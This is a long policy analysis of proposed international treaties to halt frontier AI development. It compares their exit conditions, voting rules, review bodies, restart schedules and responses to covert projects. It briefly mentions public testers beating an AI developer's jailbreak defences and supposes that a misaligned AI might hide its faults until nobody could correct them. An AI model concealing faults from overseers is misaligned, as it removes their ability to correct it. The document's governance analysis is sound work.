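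Another possible condition is that well-paid testers fail to get harmful output from a capable model. In Finke's example, a 2025 trial of Anthropic's jailbreak defences, testers spent about 3,000 hours and nobody beat the defences on all ten test cases. When Anthropic opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, members would have relaxed the halt just before they learned that the defences didn't hold.

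Finke recommends none of these conditions and thinks none would be enough alone. He would therefore leave the choice to the new organisation, which would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Some of the work could begin before any treaty, and Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and which methods could address them.

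Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice, a third of the period in MIRI's draft. He chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and he wants members to have time to stay ahead if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The plan's main weakness is that it could fail on accuracy, the property Finke ranks first. If the parties had not agreed on the exit conditions after five years, the restrictions would end however dangerous AI still was. Agreement would require 33 governments, NATO's 32 members and China, to accept the conditions. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that all 33 would accept would be 72 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 3 per cent. Finke recognises that unanimity may be unrealistic and suggests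 letting a smaller group of members decide. He sets no time limit for meeting the conditions once members have accepted them, so the halt could last indefinitely if nobody met them.

### Other proposed exits

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" both scientific consensus and public support. MIRI presents its treaty as a way to carry out this statement. Meeting the statement's two conditions would permit an end to the ban but not require one. The statement does not say who would judge whether the conditions are met, and it sets no threshold for either. Those omissions are understandable in a short public statement, but treaty negotiators would have to settle both points. They would also have to decide what to do if scientists were satisfied but the public still objected to losing its jobs.

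*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts with the same ceiling as MIRI, 10^24 FLOP, but specifies who decides when to lift it. An international agency could do so if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Because the agency would also do research on powerful AI, it would be judging its own ability. The draft also commits members only to negotiate about creating the agency, so if those talks failed, there would be no agency to lift the ceiling. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute, and that ban would remain even after the agency had lifted the ceiling.

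In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training and a limit on how fast a system may run. An international agency could lower these limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if that were safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". His plan begins with an American pause, which the United States could lift if other countries refused to take similar steps, whether or not AI had become safe.

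The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would allow people to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee their safety. An international agency would approve large training runs one at a time, so the halt would end gradually instead of by a single vote. PauseAI also requires strong democratic control. It accepts that the halt could be permanent, because alignment may be unsolvable and in that case nobody should ever train such systems. More recently, PauseAI has opposed building superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control, which also allows for a permanent halt.

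Holly Elmore writes in *Pause World* that a body like the United Nations could oversee a pause. But she thinks even a treaty between the United States and China would represent more people than AI companies do now, and other countries could build on it.

ControlAI, another campaign group, published the plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the first phase, governments would adopt measures strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would make international oversight stable, and in the third, scientists would learn how to measure intelligence and engineer safe AI. Twenty years is the target for how long the measures should work. The plan's summary contains no test for whether the scientists have succeeded.

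Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose the opposite default, in which development above a compute threshold continues under strict oversight until a network of AI safety institutes calls for a pause. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the institutes would call for one when they judged the risks unacceptable. Presumably they could end it when they judged the risks acceptable again. This default avoids halting development unnecessarily, but institutes short of money or under political pressure might never call for a pause that was needed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project would also let development continue, but spread it over perhaps a decade.

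| Proposal | What permits development | Who judges | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Consensus in the Executive Council | The United States and China | The halt continues |
| Finke | Conditions that a new organisation writes | The organisation, under terms the parties accept | The agreement ends after five years |
| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | The ban continues |
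| Miotti | "Compelling evidence" of safety | An international agency | The ceiling stays |
| Keep the Future Human | Roughly, provable safety | An international agency | The ceiling stays |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency, for each run | No large run goes ahead |
| *A Narrow Path* | A science of safe AI, with no stated test | Nobody named | The measures should hold for 20 years |
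| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing, until the institutes call a pause | AI safety institutes | Development continues under oversight |

### Who gets their way when governments disagree?

In most of these proposals, the halt continues if nobody acts. With a sunset clause, it would expire on a set date unless somebody renewed it. The difference matters only when governments disagree, because if the United States and China agree, they can end or continue the halt under either rule.

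Suppose the two governments vote every three years, and each backs lifting the halt with probability 0.7, independently of the other. Both would vote to lift it 49 per cent of the time, both would vote to keep it 9 per cent of the time, and they would disagree 42 per cent of the time. A halt that continues unless both vote to lift it would therefore have a 51 per cent chance of surviving each vote, compared with 9 per cent for a halt that expires unless both vote to renew it.

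If each vote has a 49 per cent chance of ending the open-ended halt, the expected wait is about six years. If the Council had five members, each with a veto, all five would agree to end the halt 17 per cent of the time, and the expected wait would be about 18 years.

Now suppose the governments are much keener on the halt, and each backs renewal with probability 0.9. If both must agree, the halt has an 81 per cent chance of being renewed once, but only a 12 per cent chance of being renewed ten times in a row, which would keep it in place for 30 years. If five governments must agree, the chance of ten renewals falls to about half a per cent. For two governments to have an even chance of renewing the halt ten times, each would have to back it about 97 per cent of the time. Extra vetoes therefore make an expiring halt harder to keep, although they make an open-ended one harder to end.

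Real votes would not be independent, however. Both governments would read the same research and react to the same accidents, which would make them agree more often. If they always voted the same way, with a 90 per cent chance of renewing the halt each time, it would survive ten renewals 35 per cent of the time. Rivalry could make them agree less often, since a government behind in AI might oppose lifting the halt whenever the leader wanted to lift it. If each government backed lifting it in 70 per cent of votes, both might do so together in as few as 40 per cent.

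A government's vote this year would also be a good guide to its next one, which matters even more. In the extreme case, each government decides once and never changes its vote. The open-ended halt then has a 49 per cent chance of ending at the first vote and otherwise never ends, so an average wait of six years would be badly misleading. The expiring halt would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving all ten renewals, instead of 12 per cent.

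The voting rule would also affect how governments could use their votes to bargain for other things, such as better access to chips. A government could threaten to let the halt expire under a sunset clause, or to block lifting it under an open-ended treaty, unless its demands were met.

The better default depends on whether it is worse to end a halt too early or too late. About 186 million people die every three years, a little over 2 per cent of the people now alive. Even if a successful superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, another three-year term is worthwhile on a simple count of lives if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 2 percentage points. MIRI would expect a well-funded research programme to achieve that for at least some time. Someone who thought the research had stalled could reasonably disagree.

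### Would an end date start a race?

MIRI would probably object that a fixed expiry date would encourage members to prepare for a race. Scher wants a halt to give people time for safety work, but members might instead spend its last years stockpiling chips, building data centres and planning large training runs to start on the day the restrictions ended. Finke raises the same problem and adds that members might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A known date would also help lobbyists to organise.

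The Washington Naval Treaty, which Finke includes in his survey, gives some support to this objection. It limited the size of warships from 1922 and would have continued past 1936 if nobody had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its navy was already designing battleships almost twice the permitted size, and Japan began building the first, the *Yamato*, in 1937.

But the naval treaty did not have a sunset clause. Japan could prepare because it could choose when to leave, and a member of MIRI's proposed halt could do the same by giving 12 months' notice. If a company can build a frontier data centre in four months, a year is long enough to prepare for a race. An open-ended treaty could still end in a race, but the date would be harder to predict.

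Inspectors would also see much of the physical preparation. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and the CTB would track where the chips went. It would have more trouble detecting a small team designing a training run on paper.

Uncertainty about renewal would discourage some preparation. A company that thought renewal was 90 per cent likely would expect to waste its money nine times out of ten, so it would need a payoff of more than ten times what it spent. That would rule out most investments, but perhaps not one in superintelligence. Governments might also race to prepare first if each expected the other to vote against renewal.

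A more convincing reply is that members can change what happens on the expiry date. If renewal failed, the treaty could raise the training ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP but keep the inspectors and the ban on superintelligence. A head start would then be worth much less. Members could also vote on renewal two years before the date, which would leave time for further negotiation.

This would also help prevent the sudden leap in AI capabilities that some critics expect after a long halt. A commenter on *New report*, the announcement of the draft agreement, argued that if people can choose how fast to develop AI, they can still choose to go slowly after the halt. Going slowly requires a functioning authority, and a treaty that expired completely would abolish that authority just as development resumed.

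### Letting parts of a halt expire

Members could put an expiry date on some restrictions and keep the rest open-ended. A ban on a particular research topic would be a good candidate. After three years, it might be reduced to monitoring unless the CTB renewed it and published its reasons. A mistaken ban could then end without researchers having to persuade the officials who imposed it. Letting all the research restrictions expire together would be much riskier. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, after three years of open research a run at the existing ceiling would be as powerful as a run 27 times larger had been before.

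One proposal would raise the compute limits a little every calendar day, on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump at the end of a pause. A board of experts could quickly lower the limits after a discovery that made training more efficient. At 0.1 per cent a day, the limits would rise by 44 per cent a year and take a little over six years to increase tenfold. The halt would still loosen if members did nothing, but slowly enough for them to notice and respond.

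Renewal by majority would stop one government from ending the halt just by withholding its vote. If five members each backed renewal with probability 0.9, the chance of renewing the halt ten times in a row would be 92 per cent under majority rule, compared with half a per cent under unanimity. But an outvoted United States or China could still withdraw, which could leave the treaty in force but ineffective.

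In a Council of two, a majority means both members. The nearest equivalent is to let either government renew the halt alone. This would protect the halt as well as MIRI's veto does, but a government that wanted to prolong it would have to vote publicly to do so every three years instead of doing nothing. That would be a modest improvement, because the government could face questions about its reasons.

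The treaty could also require the Council to publish its criteria for ending the halt by a set date. Finke allows five years for a similar task, though a first version might take only two or three. There needs to be a consequence for missing the deadline, since governments promised to review the whaling ban by 1990 and it is still in place. For example, an independent panel's draft could apply until the Council's members agreed on something else. A veto could then block better criteria, but the panel's would still apply. The Council should be able to revise the criteria as the science changes, but it could be required to judge each safety case by the criteria in force when the applicant filed it, so that it couldn't change the requirements during a review.

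Evidence could also trigger a review. Once a safety case had passed a basic screening, the Council might have six months to accept it or explain its refusal. American transport law contains a similar duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

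With repeated reviews, applicants could keep filing until the reviewers made a mistake. Suppose reviewers approve a bad safety case 5 per cent of the time. If they received one bad case a year for 20 years and their errors were independent, they would have a 64 per cent chance of approving at least one. Applicants should therefore have to disclose earlier rejections and show what they have changed. Each approval should also permit only a small step, such as one larger training run, so that people could recover from a mistaken approval.

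### Who would review the evidence?

The CTB would be a poor judge of when to end the halt, because its staff would have spent years running it. A separate review body could consider the CTB's evidence without depending on it for jobs or money.

The Montreal Protocol offers a partial model. Since 1990, its members have had to assess their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. If they can't reach consensus, they can adjust the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The experts only advise governments, but they report on a regular schedule even when a government would rather they didn't.

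A review body for a halt might have nine members, with three nominated by the United States, three nominated by China, and three elected by the other countries. If a finding needed six votes, neither power's nominees could block it alone, but they could with one ally. The body should include people from outside alignment research. Engineers who have assessed aircraft or nuclear reactors know how safety arguments go wrong, and security specialists are used to opponents who adapt. It should also include some people who doubt that alignment is close to solved. The Council should have to answer any published dissent.

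Members could serve a single six-year term, with a third of them leaving every two years. Members who can't be reappointed have less reason to please the government that nominated them, and the staggered terms would prevent a new American president from replacing the whole body at once. Some pressure would remain, because their government might still offer them a good job afterwards.

The reviewers would need to see the models, their training data, the CTB's measurements and the records of failed experiments. They should also be able to commission their own experiments, including runs that need an exemption from the training ceiling. Otherwise they would depend on evidence chosen by people who wanted a particular answer. Companies and governments would want to keep some of the material secret, so reviewers could study it at secure sites and publish their conclusions without the dangerous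 details. If someone withheld relevant evidence, the reviewers should assume that it would have counted against that party, whether a company hid a failed test or a government hid results that favoured resuming development.

Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition, whatever its purpose. To limit the companies' influence, the rules could require reviewers to sell any shares in AI and chip companies and promise not to work for one for several years after their term. This would exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best, but the review body could still call them as witnesses. It would also have to pay its members enough to make up for the jobs they gave up.

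The review body's staff could also become attached to the halt. To limit this, many could come on loan from universities and laboratories, with a guaranteed job to return to. The treaty could fix the body's budget for several years and give it a continuing role after the halt, so that nobody lost money by recommending an end to restrictions. For each safety case, the director could assign one team to argue for approval and another to argue against it, then swap their roles for the next case. This would give staff practice arguing both sides, though it wouldn't help if both teams shared the same false assumption.

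Governments would probably not join an agreement that let nine reviewers lift the halt. Finke would have the parties approve the exit conditions, because an organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax. But if the reviewers could only advise, the United States or China could ignore them indefinitely.

One compromise is to let the body's findings change the default. Each step would need the consent of both governments until the body found that the published criteria for that step had been met. The restriction would then expire after a year unless both governments voted to keep it. In the example where each government backs lifting with probability 0.7, the chance that a step went ahead would rise from 49 to 91 per cent. A government that objected strongly enough could still withdraw. The rule would suit limited, reversible steps, such as raising the training ceiling. Building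 superintelligence should still require the consent of both governments, even after a positive finding, because the body could be wrong and there might be no one left to correct the mistake.

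## How would development restart, and what if the halt fails first?

The least dangerous way to restart would be to raise the limits gradually, test the new systems at each step, and keep the power to stop again. If governments lifted every restriction at once, developers could immediately use all the chips, data and ideas that had built up during the halt. AI might then improve faster than it would have without a halt. If the halt collapsed, the effect would be much the same, but with less warning.

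### Why a sudden restart would be dangerous

MIRI's draft lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track them. The chips would mainly run existing models during the halt, but their owners could switch them to training afterwards. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examines a similar build-up under a different plan. It cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If the world's stock of chips grew tenfold during a halt, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take ten weeks. If it grew a hundredfold, the explosion might take two weeks, leaving very little time to notice and correct a problem.

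Ideas would accumulate too, even under a research ban, and people might not realise how good some of them were. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 28 times as efficient at 10^17. A method that researchers tried only on small models during a halt could therefore look unremarkable until the first large run afterwards. Developers would also have years of records of people using AI, which they could turn into training data.

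A long halt would also remove whatever lead one country had. A country with a six-month lead, roughly what MIRI thinks the United States has over China, can spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead. After a 20-year halt, the United States and China might have similar models and knowledge, so either could lose the race by stopping for a month of tests.

### Restarting in steps

MIRI lists a single, globally monitored project among its possible conditions for ending the halt. A single project would have nobody to race against, and inspectors could concentrate on a few sites. But whoever controlled it would become very powerful, and outsiders would have no comparable model to check its claims against. Several licensed projects could check one another's results, although they would have more reason to hurry. The governing body could reduce that pressure by making every project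 wait to take the next step until reviewers had assessed them all.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a single project, though they would also suit several. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training passed a compute threshold, and whenever they found a worrying ability. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and dissenters would have a formal way to object. The project would keep assessing whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, and would remain able to abandon rapid development if it wasn't. That would be hard for an organisation whose staff had joined to build such systems.

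At each step, the governing body might permit one training run above the old ceiling, at a secure site. Independent testers would then study the model for some months and compare it with the safety case for that step. The body would decide whether to go further, wait or go back. MIRI's draft contains a limited version of this power, since the CTB can order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour.

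A step up in the training ceiling would be reversible only while the new model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stayed in a few secure places. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public. If a developer published the new model's weights, people could keep using it even after a later vote to lower the ceiling.

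### How fast would a rising ceiling let AI improve?

If the governing body raises the training ceiling tenfold every two years, three decisions would take it from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in six years, a thousandfold increase. If training methods also improve threefold a year, the figure in MIRI's report, each operation would achieve 3^6 = 729 times as much by the end. The largest legal run would then have 729,000 times the effective compute of the largest one at the start.

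Much of that growth would happen between decisions. The largest training run known in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the restart began with methods no better than those of 2025, a legal run could match it after about three and a half years, while the ceiling was still 10^25 FLOP. The world could therefore return to the 2025 frontier without the governing body voting to allow it.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their range of five to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

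| Yearly improvement in methods | Gain from methods over six years | Total gain, with the ceiling raised 1,000-fold | Two-yearly change in the ceiling that limits total growth to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | × 10 |
| 1.8-fold | 34 | 34,000 | × 3.1 |
| Threefold | 729 | 729,000 | × 1.1 |
| Fourfold | 4,096 | 4.1 million | × 0.63 |
| 5.3-fold | 22,000 | 22 million | × 0.36 |

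A body that wanted tenfold growth every two years could raise the ceiling by only 11 per cent each time if MIRI's figure is right, and would have to lower it if Amodei's is right.

Algorithmic progress might be much slower under a ceiling. Forethought presents evidence that most past progress came from methods that work better as compute grows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Until 2022, developers were scaling up their models incorrectly, and they may have missed the mistake partly because finding it took many massive training runs. Researchers under a low ceiling would make fewer discoveries of this kind, but they might make several soon after the ceiling rose. Progress could then jump each time the ceiling was raised, which an average yearly rate would hide.

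The pace of software progress also affects how easily a rival can catch up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. A governing body should therefore measure software progress. Each year it could have a team train a model with the best current methods and record how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score. It could then base the next ceiling on that result rather than on a schedule.

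The body would also have to watch how much compute people use to run models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers two ways this could weaken a training limit. People can let a finished model work for longer on each problem, or use its output to train a better model. The analysis finds that the first method doesn't completely break the limits, but a restart that controlled only training would still leave a gap.

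### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is one of the most detailed plans for developing superintelligence slowly. It is subtitled "Plan A" because the group recommends it but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040.

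Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains the deal. The United States and China would begin it, and every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies and the others would verify that it was doing so, without a single global regulator. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

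The deal would forbid intelligence explosions but let much else continue. Companies would publish how they trained their models, so that outsiders could check for unsafe practices and rivals could catch up. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal broke down, governments would use kill switches to destroy the computing power their rivals had added since it began.

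Most advances would come from larger training runs, which are easier to monitor than new algorithms. Companies could still research algorithms, but an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Development would then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems could outperform top human experts. Even so, the economy would grow by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. Governments would use tradable compute permits to stop their economies from more than doubling each year.

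Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take much longer than a few months because a misaligned system might hide its faults until nobody could correct them. Developers might also have to stop several times and retrain with a different design. He doubts that humans alone could finish in a decade, but he thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, working at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. In three years they would do 300 billion years' worth of human work, so labour would hardly be a constraint, but people would still have to know that those researchers were aligned.

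The year 2040 is therefore an estimate, not a deadline. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause could continue indefinitely. The authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the plan is carried out. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but considers the alternatives worse.

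### How different is Plan A from MIRI's halt?

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | Below the 2025 frontier | Above the level of top human experts |
| New algorithms | Governments restrict the research | Companies publish them, and a consortium limits their use |
| Who supervises companies | National governments, under a Council run by the United States and China | National governments that verify one another's work |
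| Who works on alignment | People with existing or small models | People and expert-level AI systems |
| If alignment remains unsolved | The halt continues | The pause continues |

Some supporters of a halt argue that the two plans converge. Both need chip tracking, inspections and close cooperation between the United States and China. Once MIRI's Council started approving development, it would be running something like Plan A. On this view, a shutdown is Plan A with two or three more steps, and governments can decide later whether to take them.

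Supporters of Plan A reply that their plan requires different evidence. It would let development continue based on evidence that AIs can be controlled, without first requiring evidence that they are aligned. Many supporters of a halt think that an AI able to do the hardest alignment research would already be too dangerous to use with control alone. Plan A would also allow more safety research in the meantime than a halt would, because researchers would have new and more capable models to study.

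The convergence argument therefore works better for the last step than for the first ten years. A government following Plan A couldn't rely on controlling a superintelligence, so it would eventually need the same evidence of alignment that MIRI's Council would need. It would probably have more research to consult by then, but it would also have built much more dangerous systems.

*Executive summary*, a commentary on Plan A, defends the faster route on the grounds that treaties don't last, citing the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after 30 years. It argues that building superintelligence under good conditions is better than building it in a chaotic race later. If an agreement has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it has an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30. This favours Plan A if alignment takes about a decade with the help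 of AI, but not if it takes 30 years with or without that help.

But a collapse would probably be worse under Plan A. Forethought calculates that the stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. That growth would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times as fast in 2033 and 600 times as fast in 2040, when it might take less than a day. The United States would also start any new race with a smaller advantage. It would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent, compared with 80 and 8 per cent before the deal.

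Plan A would let America and China destroy each other's computing power if the halt failed. America's data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other. Forethought doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because it fears retaliation, but here the country that discovered the cheating would have to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

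### Staying in the halt or racing

Under either plan, a government might suspect that a rival was cheating. Scher and colleagues concede that it might then consider ending the agreement and racing. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. By their assumptions about chip performance, a cluster of that size could match the largest training run of 2025 in about 19 months, and 100,000 H100s could do it in about two months.

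*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* defends the plan partly on the grounds that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If its methods improved threefold a year, it would need about three years to make up the difference, though a small secret team would probably improve more slowly. The same project would be a bigger threat under MIRI's halt, because legal developers would have stopped advancing, whereas under Plan A they would stay far ahead of it.

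A leader who received a warning would have to compare the risk of racing with the risk of holding back. Suppose a covert superintelligence would have a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, such as extinction or domination by a rival, and the leader's own rushed project would have a 20 per cent chance. If racing were certain to beat the covert project, it would be safer than holding back whenever the chance that the covert project was real and would succeed exceeded one in three. If racing gave only an even chance of winning, its risk would be 40 per cent, and the threshold would rise to two in three. Someone who thinks any rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has no reason to race, even if others are cheating.

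Warnings can also be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has such a project, and that intelligence agencies would raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if it did and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. After one alarm, the chance that the project is real is only about 30 per cent. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise it to 77 per cent. A leader should therefore be very reluctant to end the agreement on the first report.

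MIRI's draft lets leaders seek that second source. A government that raises a concern must get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, and it can ask for a challenge inspection. Five days might be too long if an intelligence explosion could finish in one, but MIRI's lower ceiling means that most cheaters would start much further from superintelligence than they would under Plan A. The draft's last resort is a military strike, which might stop a small country's project but could start a war with a nuclear power over a false alarm.

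The critics who ran war games of a halt found that it often broke down, which they take as a reason to make leaving harder and to get useful safety research done early. They also worry that after 30 years more countries and companies would be able to build dangerous AI, making any new deal harder to negotiate. They did not say how many games they had run or how the halts had failed. War games are good at revealing ways an agreement could fail but much worse at estimating how often it would, because players go through years of crises in a short time and don't have to live with the results.

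### Preparing for an early end

Governments could make the halt's collapse less dangerous by limiting the number of chips. Scher and colleagues say that if members dismantled existing chips and the factories that supply them, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a more permissive draft so that people could keep using existing AI. Dismantling the industry would make any hidden chips more valuable, because nobody else would have many. As a compromise, governments could keep the existing stock but stop it from growing.

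Forethought leans towards something similar for Plan A, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while developers slowly improve software. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable ones. One drawback is that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. Another is that larger models may be safer than smaller ones that reason in ways people can't read.

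Governments should also decide in advance what they would do with only a few months' warning. Researchers could maintain a plan specifying which safety methods to use, which tests to run, and what results should stop a training run. If one country kept a team ready to carry out such a plan, its rivals might reasonably take the team for a covert project. A joint American and Chinese team would cause less suspicion, and the two governments could expand it if a third country cheated.

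Safety researchers could publish their results as they got them, so that even a covert project would have access to the best available safety methods. The CTB would have to withhold the few results that also made models more capable. The joint infrastructure protection and rapid-response system in MIRI's staged plan would still be useful if the agreement failed.

Forethought raises the possibility that reliable AI systems could bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation, so that politicians couldn't back down. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the chance to wait for a second report. If such a system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of attacking by mistake within a decade.
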